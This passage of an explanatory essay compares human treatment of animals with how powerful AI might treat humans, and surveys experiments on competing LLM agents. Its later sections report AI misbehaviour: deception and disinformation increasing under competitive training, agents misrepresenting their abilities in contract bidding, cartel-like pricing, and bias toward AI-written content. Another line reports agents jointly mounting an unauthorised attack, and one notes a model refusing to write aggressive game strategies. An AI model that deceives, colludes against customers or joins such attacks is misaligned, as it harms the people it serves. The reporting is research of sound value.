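Svenning and colleagues argue that climate cannot explain this pattern. Earlier ice ages were at least as severe, but they did not selectively remove large animals. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America for 16 million years before they disappeared. Most of the extinct species lived in temperate or tropical regions, and many could live in a range of climates. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) estimates the past numbers of 139 living species from their genomes. More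 than 90% of these surviving species had also declined sharply, and the declines matched human expansion better than climate change.

North America is the most disputed case. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, roughly estimated how many people and large animals were alive in each period from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, animal numbers fell when the climate cooled but showed no relationship with human numbers. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had analysed the same dates and linked three extinctions to hunting and five to climate. Stewart and colleagues replied that the earlier method confused changes in population with uncertainty about the dates.

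Human numbers are hard to measure for the period that matters most, when people first arrive in a new land. Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, simulated hunters who arrive and wipe out their prey. The first arrivals are so few that archaeologists would probably miss them, so a real effect of hunting could be hard to see in the dates. But the simulation assumes that hunting caused the extinction, so it cannot be used as evidence for that. Archaeologists have also found few sites where people clearly killed large animals. *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026), an article in the Hungarian history magazine Múlt-kor, describes new research suggesting that stone tools found beside the bones of mammoths and other very large animals may sometimes be signs of scavenging.

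Cantalapiedra, Lazagabaster and colleagues (*Lower speciation, not higher extinction, drove African megaherbivore diversity collapse*, 2026) analysed 3,327 fossil finds and concluded that Africa's giant plant-eaters had dwindled over millions of years, mainly because few new species replaced those that died out. The decline began long before any human ancestor could have hunted them effectively. Humans are still the best explanation for the worldwide losses of the last 50,000 years, but climate probably contributed in some regions.

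Hunters could have caused these extinctions without killing many animals, because large mammals breed slowly. If a population of 10,000 can grow by at most 3% a year, it can replace 300 animals in the first year. Hunters who kill 500 every year would wipe it out in about 31 years, even if nobody wanted that. A band that spares an animal may only be leaving it for the next band, so competition between groups of similar power makes restraint harder.

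### What the world's mammals weigh

In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated the mass of all life on Earth. By their figures, livestock made up about 60% of the mass of mammals, humans 36% and wild mammals only 4%. The figure for wild mammals was rough, and members of the same group replaced it in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023). They put wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes, or 3 kg per person, with a plausible range of 13 to 38 million tonnes, and marine mammals at about 40 million tonnes. According to Scientific American, the researchers had population counts for only 392 land species, about 6% of the total. These included many of the heaviest and most numerous animals, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rest.

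A 2025 study from the same laboratory followed the totals back to 1850. The Weizmann Institute's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) gives these figures, in millions of tonnes:

| | 1850 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Wild land mammals | about 70 | about 20 |
| Wild marine mammals | about 130 | about 40 |
| Humans and domesticated mammals | about 200 | about 1,100 |

Cattle alone now make up 38% of the total, according to Our World in Data, slightly more than humans do.

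The older figures are less certain. Nautilus reports that the researchers assumed a species' numbers had not changed since 1850 if there were no historical records for it, so the true decline may be larger. Luca Santini and colleagues have challenged the present-day figure as too low. They used local population densities and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 land species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that about 85% of this came from ten species, for which the method gave implausibly high numbers. But even if wild land mammals weighed three times as much as the 2023 estimate, livestock and pets would outweigh them by more than ten to one.

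### Extinctions today and the Living Planet Index

Biologists compare the present extinction rate with the background rate, the rate at which species died out before humans had much effect. If the background rate is one extinction a year for every million species, a group of 10,000 species will lose one per century. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) puts the present rate at 100 times the background rate or more. At 100 times the background rate, the group would lose 100 species per century, or 1%.

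This is extremely fast by geological standards, though most species have survived so far. *Circling the drain* counts a little under 700 vertebrate species known to have died out in the last 520 years, including those that survive only in captivity. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, found that 102 genera (groups of closely related species) had been lost in 500 years. Most were mammals or birds, and only four were ray-finned fish, which have thousands of genera.

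Scientists have no agreed definition of a mass extinction, as *A Sixth Mass Extinction?* points out, though people often call the present losses the sixth. One common threshold is the loss of three-quarters of all species, which would take almost 14,000 years at 1% per century. But the rate could rise. Svenning and colleagues report that about 47% of living mammal species weighing 10 kg or more are threatened with extinction.

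The best-known measure of wildlife decline, the Living Planet Index, fell by 73% between 1970 and 2022. Ritchie explains in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (2026) that this figure is the average change in 35,803 populations of vertebrates. Many people misread it as the share of the world's wild animals that has been lost. Half of the populations were shrinking, 43% were growing and 7% were stable.

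The index uses a geometric mean to average the proportional changes in populations, so it can fall even when the total number of animals rises. Suppose one population falls from 100 to 1, or 0.01 times its original size, while another doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. The geometric mean of these changes is the square root of 0.01 × 2, or about 0.14, so the average decline is 86%. The total number of animals, however, has risen from 1,100 to 2,001.

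The result also depends on how much weight each population gets. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, found a decline of 20% between 1970 and 2012 without weighting, and 58% when they gave more weight to regions and groups with more species. The weighting corrects for the large number of studies in places like Europe, but it makes the index depend heavily on the places with the least data. Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024), in *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, argue that the calculation exaggerates declines, and that increases and decreases in the same data roughly balance. The index is good evidence that many populations are in serious trouble, but a poor measure of how much wildlife humans have destroyed.

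### Animals killed for food

People kill about 80 billion farmed birds and mammals for food each year. Governments report these animals by number but fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate how many fish are killed.

Mood and Brooke (2024), in *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually*, estimated the number of fish caught by dividing the reported catch of each kind by its average weight. The world's fishing fleets landed about 77 million tonnes a year between 2000 and 2019, or 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish averaging about 35 to 70 grams each. More than a quarter of the fish were anchoveta, a small fish that companies mostly grind into meal and oil to feed other animals. With the same method, Mood, Lara and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually*, estimated that people killed 124 billion farmed fish in 2019 (range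 78 to 171 billion). That was nine times as many as in 1990, and it excludes fish that died before slaughter.

Most farmed animals live in intensive systems, where farmers keep large numbers of them indoors or in crowded pens. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, estimates that about three-quarters of farmed land animals and almost all farmed fish worldwide live this way. Its estimate for the United States is 99%, which is fairly reliable because the government's farm census records how many animals each farm keeps. The worldwide estimates rely on much rougher assumptions about other countries.

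Farming also harms wild animals, mostly unintentionally. Livestock production takes up more than a quarter of the world's land surface, according to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, and much of that land could otherwise support wildlife.

The egg industry shows what can happen to animals that people have no use for. Male chicks of egg-laying breeds do not lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat, so hatcheries kill about seven billion of them a year, usually within a day of hatching. Germany and France banned most of this killing in 2022, after companies had developed ways to identify male embryos inside the egg. These methods add a cent or two to the cost of each egg.

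### The meat chicken

Chickens descend mainly from the red junglefowl, a shy bird of Asian forests. In 2018 Carys Bennett and colleagues estimated that about 23 billion chickens were alive at any one time, with a greater total mass than all other birds combined. If evolutionary success is measured by number of descendants, the red junglefowl is by far the most successful bird.

Breeding companies compete to sell farmers birds that produce the most meat from the least feed. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues compared a modern breed with two that scientists had kept unchanged since 1957 and 1978. After 56 days on the same feed, the 1957 birds averaged 0.9 kg, the 1978 birds 1.8 kg and the modern birds 4.2 kg. The difference was almost entirely genetic, since the birds lived in the same conditions.

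Growing so fast puts a heavy strain on the legs and heart. Toby Knowles and colleagues examined 51,000 birds on British farms in 2008, at an average age of 40 days. Nearly 28% walked badly and about 3% could hardly walk at all. Breeders have also selected for stronger legs for several decades, and some defects have become rarer. The parents of meat chickens have to live long enough to breed, but they would become too fat to stay healthy if they ate as much as they wanted. Farmers often give them less than half that amount while they are growing, and many of them are hungry for much of their lives.

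Nobody bred these birds to suffer. Farmers want healthy chickens as long as that is profitable, but a flock can make money even if many of the birds are in pain. If slower-growing birds cost 20% more to raise, a farmer who switches to them alone will lose customers to cheaper rivals, even if every farmer would like to switch.

Many food companies tried to solve this problem by promising to buy slower-growing breeds by 2026. In Britain several restaurant chains, including KFC and Nando's, have abandoned the promise. The Humane League, an animal charity, argued in court that English law already prohibits keeping birds whose genes make them suffer, but the Court of Appeal dismissed its case in December 2024.

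### Whales and great apes

Whalers killed almost three million whales in the twentieth century. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to ban commercial whaling from 1986. Some populations have grown greatly since. In 2019 Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated that humpbacks in the western South Atlantic had recovered from about 450 in the 1950s to about 25,000, or 93% of their number before whaling. Other species, such as the Antarctic blue whale, remain very rare. The Weizmann Institute estimates that the total mass of marine mammals is still only about 30% of what it was in 1850.

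The whaling ban cost most countries very little. Whales were so scarce by the 1960s that Britain and the Netherlands gave up Antarctic whaling, and manufacturers could use vegetable and mineral oils instead of whale oil. Some governments wanted to save whales so that people could hunt them again later. But many voters had come to care about whales for their own sake, partly because of a popular 1970 record of humpback songs, and countries that had never hunted whales joined the Commission to vote for a ban.

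Countries with active whaling industries were less willing to stop. Norway and Iceland still allow commercial whaling, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 to resume it. Iceland suspended its hunt in the summer of 2023 because many whales took too long to die, but in late 2024 it issued new five-year permits. The company that hunts fin whales there had a permit for 2025 but cancelled its season because of low prices in Japan.

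Great apes have benefited most from their similarity to us. New Zealand banned nearly all experiments on them in 1999, and the US government stopped funding invasive research on chimpanzees in 2015. An expert committee had found that scientists no longer needed chimpanzees for most of this work, so little research was lost, but the government acted largely on principle.

Apes have done worse where protecting them is expensive. Indonesian law has protected orangutans for decades, but in 2018 Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 of them to logging, plantations, mining and hunting between 1999 and 2015. Mountain gorillas, by contrast, have increased from a few hundred in the early 1980s to more than 1,000. Tourists pay US$1,500 each to visit them in Rwanda, and some of the money goes to nearby villages. Rangers have also died protecting gorillas, which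 is hard to explain by tourism alone.

Some lawyers have tried to win rights for animals so that their protection does not depend on anyone's goodwill. In January 2025 the Supreme Court of Colorado rejected a case on behalf of five zoo elephants, ruling that only persons have the right to challenge unlawful imprisonment. A Michigan appeals court rejected a similar case for seven chimpanzees later that year.

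### Cruelty laws and cages

The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822. In 1835 it extended protection to dogs and banned bear-baiting and cockfighting. Supporters had several motives. Jeremy Bentham had argued in 1789 that the treatment of animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not on whether they can reason or talk. Others feared that people who were cruel to animals would become cruel to other people. Members of Parliament were also more willing to ban the sports of the poor than their own, and fox hunting with dogs remained legal in England until 2005.

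Nearly every country with cruelty laws makes exceptions for ordinary farming. All 50 American states treat serious cruelty as a felony, but many exempt common farm practices. The federal government does not apply its humane slaughter law to chickens, although they make up more than nine in ten of the land animals Americans kill for food. Cruelty laws therefore require almost no sacrifice from most people. They restrain people who enjoy hurting animals but affect far fewer animals than farming does.

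Campaigns against cages are a better test because they affect animals that people use. A typical American battery cage gives each hen less space than a sheet of letter paper. The European Union banned such cages from 2012 but still allows larger ones. Several American states have banned both the cages and the sale of eggs from caged hens. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from well under 20% in 2016 to more than 40% in 2025.

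This cost people money. In 2015 William Matthews and Daniel Sumner found that eggs from one cage-free system cost 36% more to produce than eggs from ordinary cages. If a dozen eggs from caged hens costs a dollar to produce, someone who eats 280 eggs a year would pay about $8 more for cage-free eggs. That is a small sacrifice, but the hens do nothing extra in return, so the motive must be sympathy or principle. Many companies also acted because campaigners threatened their reputations. As with the abolition of slavery, people who cared about a powerless group put pressure on others who cared less.

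People also seem more willing to vote for this cost than to pay it in a shop. In 2016, 78% of voters in Massachusetts supported a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, when most Americans were still buying such eggs. Some voters may not have thought about prices, but a law also solves a public goods problem. One shopper who buys cage-free eggs pays the full extra cost and helps only a few hens, while a voter who supports a ban agrees to pay only if everyone else does too.

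Higher prices have put these laws under pressure. Bird flu killed tens of millions of American hens, and in early 2025 eggs cost more than $6 a dozen on average. That February, Nevada suspended its cage-free rule for 120 days. In 2023 the US Supreme Court had upheld California's ban on pork from farms that keep sows in very small crates, and in June 2025 it refused to hear another challenge to the ban. But in July the federal government sued California over its egg rules, which it blamed for high prices, and members of Congress introduced a bill to override such state laws.

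Europe has moved unevenly towards banning cages for farmed animals. In 2021, after 1.4 million people had signed a petition, the European Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline, and the petitioners took it to court. In January 2026 the British government began consulting on ending the use of cages for laying hens in England by 2032.

### Dogs and wolves

Dogs were probably useful before people loved them. They descend from wolves that began living near people more than 14,000 years ago, and they helped with hunting and guarding. Most pet dogs in rich countries now do no work, yet their owners spend large sums on food and medical care, mainly out of affection. But affection doesn't always protect dogs. Many people love pugs for their flat faces, and breeders have made those faces so flat that many pugs struggle to breathe.

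South Korea passed a law in January 2024 to end the dog meat trade by 2027. By the time it passed, the number of pet owners had grown and most of the demand for dog meat had gone. In a 2022 Gallup Korea survey, only 8% of people said they had eaten dog meat in the past year, down from 27% in 2015. Most Koreans therefore had to change little, and the government offered to compensate the farmers.

Stray dogs are much less secure. A 2024 Turkish law required towns to round up strays and allowed towns to kill those that were sick or aggressive. Turkey's Constitutional Court refused to overturn it in 2025. In August 2025, after reports of bites and rabies, India's Supreme Court ordered officials in Delhi to move all stray dogs permanently into shelters. Protests followed, and within two weeks the court allowed most of the dogs to return to the streets once they had been vaccinated and sterilised.

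Wolves are the same species as dogs, or nearly so, but people have mostly treated them as enemies. They have recovered under legal protection in Europe, where Svenning and colleagues report that their numbers have grown by more than 1,800% since the 1960s. Wolves are of little direct use to most Europeans, so their recovery is one of the clearest cases of people accepting losses for the sake of a wild animal. A 2023 report for the European Commission estimated that wolves kill about 0.065% of the EU's sheep each year. These losses are small overall but fall on a small number of farmers, and in June 2025 the EU weakened the wolf's legal protection so that member countries could allow hunting more easily.

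### What makes people care about an animal

People care more about animals that resemble them. In 2019 Aurélien Miralles and colleagues showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs from 52 species and asked which of the two they understood better emotionally, or which they would save from death. On average, people felt less for a species the longer ago its ancestors had separated from ours. This helps to explain why people give apes special treatment and worry so little about fish. Sympathy that evolved for children would also spread more easily to animals with expressive faces than to fish such as anchoveta.

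People treat pigs much worse than dogs, and similarity does not explain why. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate the mental abilities of 32 animals and found that they attributed less of a mind to the animals they considered more edible. In a second experiment, meat-eaters saw a picture of a sheep or a cow and read that it would go either to another field to graze or to slaughter. They attributed less of a mind to the animal going to slaughter, even though nothing about the animal itself had changed. This suggests that people choosing to eat simpler animals is not the whole explanation for the first result.

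Simply calling an animal food can have a similar effect. In 2011 Boyka Bratanova and colleagues described a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea to 80 people. Those who read that local people ate it thought it less able to suffer and less deserving of moral concern. Whether people had killed the animal or found it dead made no difference, so participants were not just excusing the killing.

Evidence about animal minds may do the least to help the animals people use most. In a 2016 study, Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan told participants about highly intelligent animals. Participants gave intelligence more moral weight when the animal was a tapir or an imaginary alien creature than when it was a pig.

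These experiments measure opinions, usually over a few minutes, and most of the participants came from rich Western countries. They suggest that using animals can reduce people's concern for them, but they don't show how large this effect is in everyday life. The usual ranking of species is also not entirely fixed. In 2021 Matti Wilks and colleagues asked American children and adults whom they would save from sinking boats. Children aged five to nine were much more willing than adults to save several dogs instead of one person, and many of them valued a dog's life as much as a human's.

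## Experiments with AI agents that compete or evolve

Researchers have put AI agents into competition with one another. These experiments are the closest thing to a direct test of whether the human result carries over to AI, since nobody can yet observe AI systems with as much power over people as people have over hens. Most of these agents are large language models, programs that learned to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. Researchers give them the rules of a game, and they reply with a move or a strategy.

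### A donation game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether indirect reciprocity would develop among copies of the same model. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. Twelve agents read the rules, and each writes a one-sentence strategy.
2. Each agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds the agents form pairs, and one member of each pair gives away as much as it likes. The other receives twice that amount. The pairings give nobody a chance to return a favour directly.
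3. Before giving, a donor sees what share of its wealth the recipient gave away in the previous round, and how that recipient's own partner had behaved before that, going back up to three rounds.
4. The six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write strategies of their own.
5. The game starts again, for ten generations in all.

Each agent would finish with 10 units if nobody ever gave anything. If everyone always gave everything, the group's wealth would double in almost every round and the average would reach 30,720 units.

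The outcome depended on the model. Over five runs per model, agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much richer on average from one generation to the next. Those based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those based on OpenAI's GPT-4o became slightly poorer. The Claude agents succeeded in only three of their five runs. The first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its wealth in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Five runs are too few to show that the first generation must give away some minimum share for later ones to succeed, but such a threshold would not be surprising, since tit-for-tat also has to be fairly common before it can spread.

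In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents did better with this option, though they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

Vallinder and Hughes did not run a version in which survivors were chosen at random. Claude may make advice more generous each time it rewrites the advice, in which case giving would have risen without any selection.

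*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included this control in an experiment on a different task. Twenty agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced it. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. Another paid for any answer, right or wrong, but charged for each token (a short piece of text) that an agent wrote. Its agents came to write about half as much, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

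In the control, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise could be chance, since there were only ten runs, but its size shows why such experiments need a control.

Accuracy fell in the second market because accurate answers took more text, which cost more. The agents did not decide to give worse answers to save money, since they did not know the payment rules and had no memory of earlier rounds. The drop was a side effect, much as breeding chickens for fast growth left many of them lame. A market could erode honesty or care in the same way if they added to an agent's costs, even if nobody wanted that.

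### Evolving strategies for the prisoner's dilemma

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for matches of 1,000 rounds. The researchers turned the strategies into code and let populations of 12 players evolve. Players with higher scores were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a random player until only one type was left. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

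The table shows how often aggressive players took over. The ranges cover the different models and three ways of wording the request. If scores made no difference, aggressive players would take over at a rate equal to their starting share.

| Aggressive share at start | Moves reversed by accident | Two older models | Four newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | None | 4–19% | 2–27% |
| 33% | 10% | 15–37% | 14–40% |
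| 67% | None | 35–66% | 12–65% |
| 67% | 10% | 41–63% | 52–77% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggressive players in both generations of models. When there were errors and most players were aggressive, the other players mostly lost this advantage. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors protect aggressive players because a partner cannot tell an attack from an accident. The newer models were not clearly more or less cooperative than the older ones, and Zúñiga Bolívar found that results depended more on which company made the model than on its age.

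Aggressive strategies sometimes took over and still cooperated with one another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the aggressive ones took over in 59% of runs that began with an aggressive majority, up from 12% before the rewriting. But the rewritten aggressive strategies averaged 2.4 points a round against one another, compared with 1.0 before. Constant cooperation earns 3 points a round and constant defection earns 1, so they must have cooperated a good deal.

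Matches of 1,000 rounds also favor cooperators. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments with much shorter matches, in which models chose each move during play. The population began with two copies each of a Gemini model, an OpenAI model and ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat. Strategies that scored well gained copies over five phases.

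With the usual payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a partner who never forgives a defection is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance of another round. When that chance was 90%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 88%. When it was 25%, Gemini cooperated in 2% and GPT-4o mini in 96%. Gemini then grew from two of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase.

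Each tournament ran only once, so the exact numbers mean little. But Gemini behaved like a calculating player, and it replaced GPT-4o mini, which kept cooperating regardless. GPT-4o mini may have misunderstood its situation, so its cooperation is not evidence that it cared about its partners, but selection would have removed it whether or not it did.

### Free-riding in larger groups

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents play a 15-round public goods game, seven to a game. Each agent received 20 units a round, and the organiser multiplied contributions by 1.6. Agents could join a group whose members could reward and fine one another, or a group without these powers.

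Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, contributed 18.7 units on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar experiment. OpenAI's o1-mini, a "reasoning" model trained to work through a problem before answering, contributed only 5.4. It gave 5 units or fewer 69% of the time, and its written explanation in one round was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning itself corrupts, as the title suggests. A later reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 units at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The highest setting had only one run, as did another of the reasoning models. The models also differed in other aspects of their training, so reasoning may not explain the difference between Llama and o1-mini.

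Competition seems to produce much less cooperation in large groups than in small ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write selfish and public-spirited strategies. They simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the choices of users with higher payoffs. In a public goods game with groups of four, 40% of users ended up with public-spirited strategies, and the groups achieved 65% of the possible gains. With groups of 64, these figures fell to 11% and 4%. In a game about sharing a natural resource, the share of possible gains achieved similarly fell from 91% to 15%.

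Part of the difference comes from the rules. The organiser doubled contributions whatever the group's size, so a player who contributed 1 unit lost 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.97 in a group of 64. Players also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not direct help towards cooperators. Adding reputations might have sustained cooperation in the larger groups.

### Competition for customers and votes

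In all these games, the agents could benefit only one another. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience's approval. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model simulated 20 audience members, who chose between pairs of messages, and training reinforced the winning messages. A further model checked the results for deception and other harms.

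The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after the more effective of their two training methods.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist language in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
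| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were told to stay truthful. El and Zou's summary reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which looks more alarming than the same increase in absolute terms, from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen. Llama's disinformation rate fell. El and Zou compared the trained models only with the originals. Training other copies on randomly chosen messages would help show how much of the change came from competition.

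Real sellers could still face considerable pressure to use such a model. When people compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training, they preferred the later ones 56% of the time. A company that refused to use the trained model would lose some customers to one that used it.

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after each contest. The agents increasingly misrepresented what they could do, without being prompted to deceive, and honest strategies declined. The simulation left out much of the long-term damage that lying does to a real firm's reputation, so it lacked one of the conditions that Millidge thinks cooperative values need.

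### Cartels among AI sellers

Customers can also lose when sellers cooperate. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper seller gets all the customers. They first tested seven standard learning algorithms, which have no knowledge of human language. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 possible pairings had settled at prices near cost.

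Language models could keep prices well above that level, depending on how the researchers set them up. Prices stayed high when each model chose a new price every period and could see the full history of its rival's prices. They moved towards cost when the models worked from summaries and revised their pricing plans only every 25 periods. A seller's technical choices can therefore determine whether its customers face something like cartel prices.

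In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested whether sellers in a simulated market were cooperating, which high prices alone do not show. They copied the market while it was running and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price. If the other seller cuts its own price in response, by enough to make the first cut unprofitable, it is enforcing the cartel.

Researchers trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different rivals. It learned to keep prices high against a rival that copied its last price, but it did not learn to punish price cuts. When the rival kept undercutting it, the model learned to match the cuts. Each trained model then faced a copy of itself, and both pairs earned almost as much as a cartel would. Only the pair trained against the undercutting rival enforced its high prices, and it did so in only four of nine training runs. Among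 nine language models not specially trained for the game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts.

Most of these models therefore kept prices high out of habit or misunderstanding, which is not cooperation in the biologists' sense, though customers pay the same high price either way.

### Who gains from the cooperation

Vallinder and Hughes raise the same worry at the end of their paper. They want agents that cooperate when it benefits people but refuse to collude against them, and they leave open how to produce such agents. Their donation game has no people in it, so it can't be used to distinguish these agents from ones that care only about one another.

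In *AI-AI Bias* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Walter Laurito and colleagues studied a more direct way AI systems might favour one another. They asked language models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the item with the AI-written description, and did so more often than the study's human judges. This suggests that the AI-written descriptions were not simply better, although there were few human judges.

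Similarly, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models tend to rate their own summaries higher than those written by other models or by people.

Such a bias need not involve loyalty, since a model may just prefer a familiar style. It could still do harm if AI systems screen job applications or choose suppliers, because people who write for themselves would lose out to those who pay for AI help.

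In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported a real incident in which hundreds of AI agents cooperated in an unauthorised attack on another company.

### What the agents brought with them

The cooperation in these experiments may owe more to the models' training than to competition. Language models are trained on many human stories and arguments about fairness, as well as the research on the prisoner's dilemma. Companies then train them to be helpful and avoid harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy when Willis and colleagues described the game as a collaboration between academic researchers, so they had to change the scenario to commercial engineering. Both models in that study also wrote neutral strategies that cooperated about as much as their cooperative ones.

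Tran and Yu tested simple programs that learn only by trial and error, in a market where a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. The programs kept prices well above the competitive level and punished price cuts severely. Some cooperation can therefore develop without any human example, though here it came at the customers' expense.

Most of the experiments were also small. The donation game had 12 rounds and the public goods games had 15 or 20. Selection usually acted on short written instructions or strategies and left the underlying model unchanged. None of the models tested was among the most capable available at the end of 2026. Over many more generations, competition might gradually remove what the models inherited from people, or preserve the parts that proved useful.

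No experiment here includes a party that the agents could safely mistreat, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. The players in each game start with equal resources and similar powers, and the customers and voters can always choose someone else. Researchers could fill part of this gap by adding recipients who never become donors to the donation game, and by hiding from the other agents how each donor treats these recipients. An agent that gave to them would lose resources and get nothing back, so generosity that lasted through many generations of selection would be hard to explain as reciprocity.

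## Whether the treatment of animals is the better comparison for AI

For now, anyone predicting how very powerful AI systems would treat humans has to reason from comparisons. Hume described a useful test case in 1751, in the section of his second *Enquiry* called *Of Justice*. He imagined people living among creatures that could reason but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or make anyone "feel the effects of their resentment".

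Hume thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice. The creatures could own nothing securely and would have to give up whatever people wanted, with human compassion as their only protection. This follows from Hume's view that rules of justice exist because they are useful. If everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property, and after a shipwreck people may seize whatever will save them. Likewise, the strong gain nothing by promising to respect the belongings of creatures that can't fight back.

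Hume wrote that this was plainly the situation between people and animals. He added that Europeans had been "tempted" to imagine they had the same relation to Native Americans, and had thrown off even the restraints of humanity. Men in many countries held women in something like slavery, though Hume thought women could usually break up the men's alliance against them by charming some of the men. Salter argues in *Hume and mutual advantage* that it is a mistake to read Hume as justifying the seizure of defenceless peoples' land, because mutual advantage is only the part of his theory that explains how property and promises began.

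### A reply to justice as mutual advantage

Some later philosophers based justice on mutual advantage. One of them, David Gauthier, conceded that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall "beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Nussbaum's *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003) rejects the underlying assumption that justice begins with a bargain among people of roughly equal power. She describes Sesha, a woman in her late twenties who will never walk, talk or read, but who sways to music and hugs her parents. Sesha could never repay the cost of her care, but Nussbaum argues that a just society must support her as an equal citizen from the start, not only after the others have settled their bargain.

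In *Justice and Reciprocity*, Lister (2010) tries to keep a role for reciprocity by distinguishing people who are unable to contribute from people who refuse to. He argues that only those who refuse fail to treat others as equals, so only they weaken their claim to a fair share.

These are arguments about what the strong ought to do, and powerful AI systems might ignore them. But Sesha's case also matters for prediction, because it shows that people sometimes protect those who can give nothing back. The economist Robert Sugden describes how this could become a stable practice. Before the welfare state, workers in some British communities collected money for any colleague too sick to work. Suppose such a scheme has ten members, two of whom can never contribute. Each week one member, at random, falls sick, and everyone else who can contribute gives 1 unit, which is worth 3 to the recipient.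 Each contributor then gains 1.2 units a week on average, even though the scheme also supports the two who can't contribute.

Excluding the two would raise this to 1.4. But under the rules, anyone who refuses to help them loses their own claim to help until they contribute again. If the scheme has at least an even chance of continuing each week, a contributor loses more by refusing than they save, so contributors keep protecting the two. If six members out of ten were like these two, contributors would gain nothing from the scheme.

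A scheme that left the two out would be just as stable. Sugden suggests that people would include them for humane reasons, or because "everyone should contribute" easily becomes "everyone should contribute if they can". *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* also concludes that such arrangements can protect vulnerable people but are not guaranteed to. A society of AI systems could therefore maintain a rule that protects humans without giving up much, but some of its members would probably have to care about humans before it adopted one.

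### What makes a comparison informative

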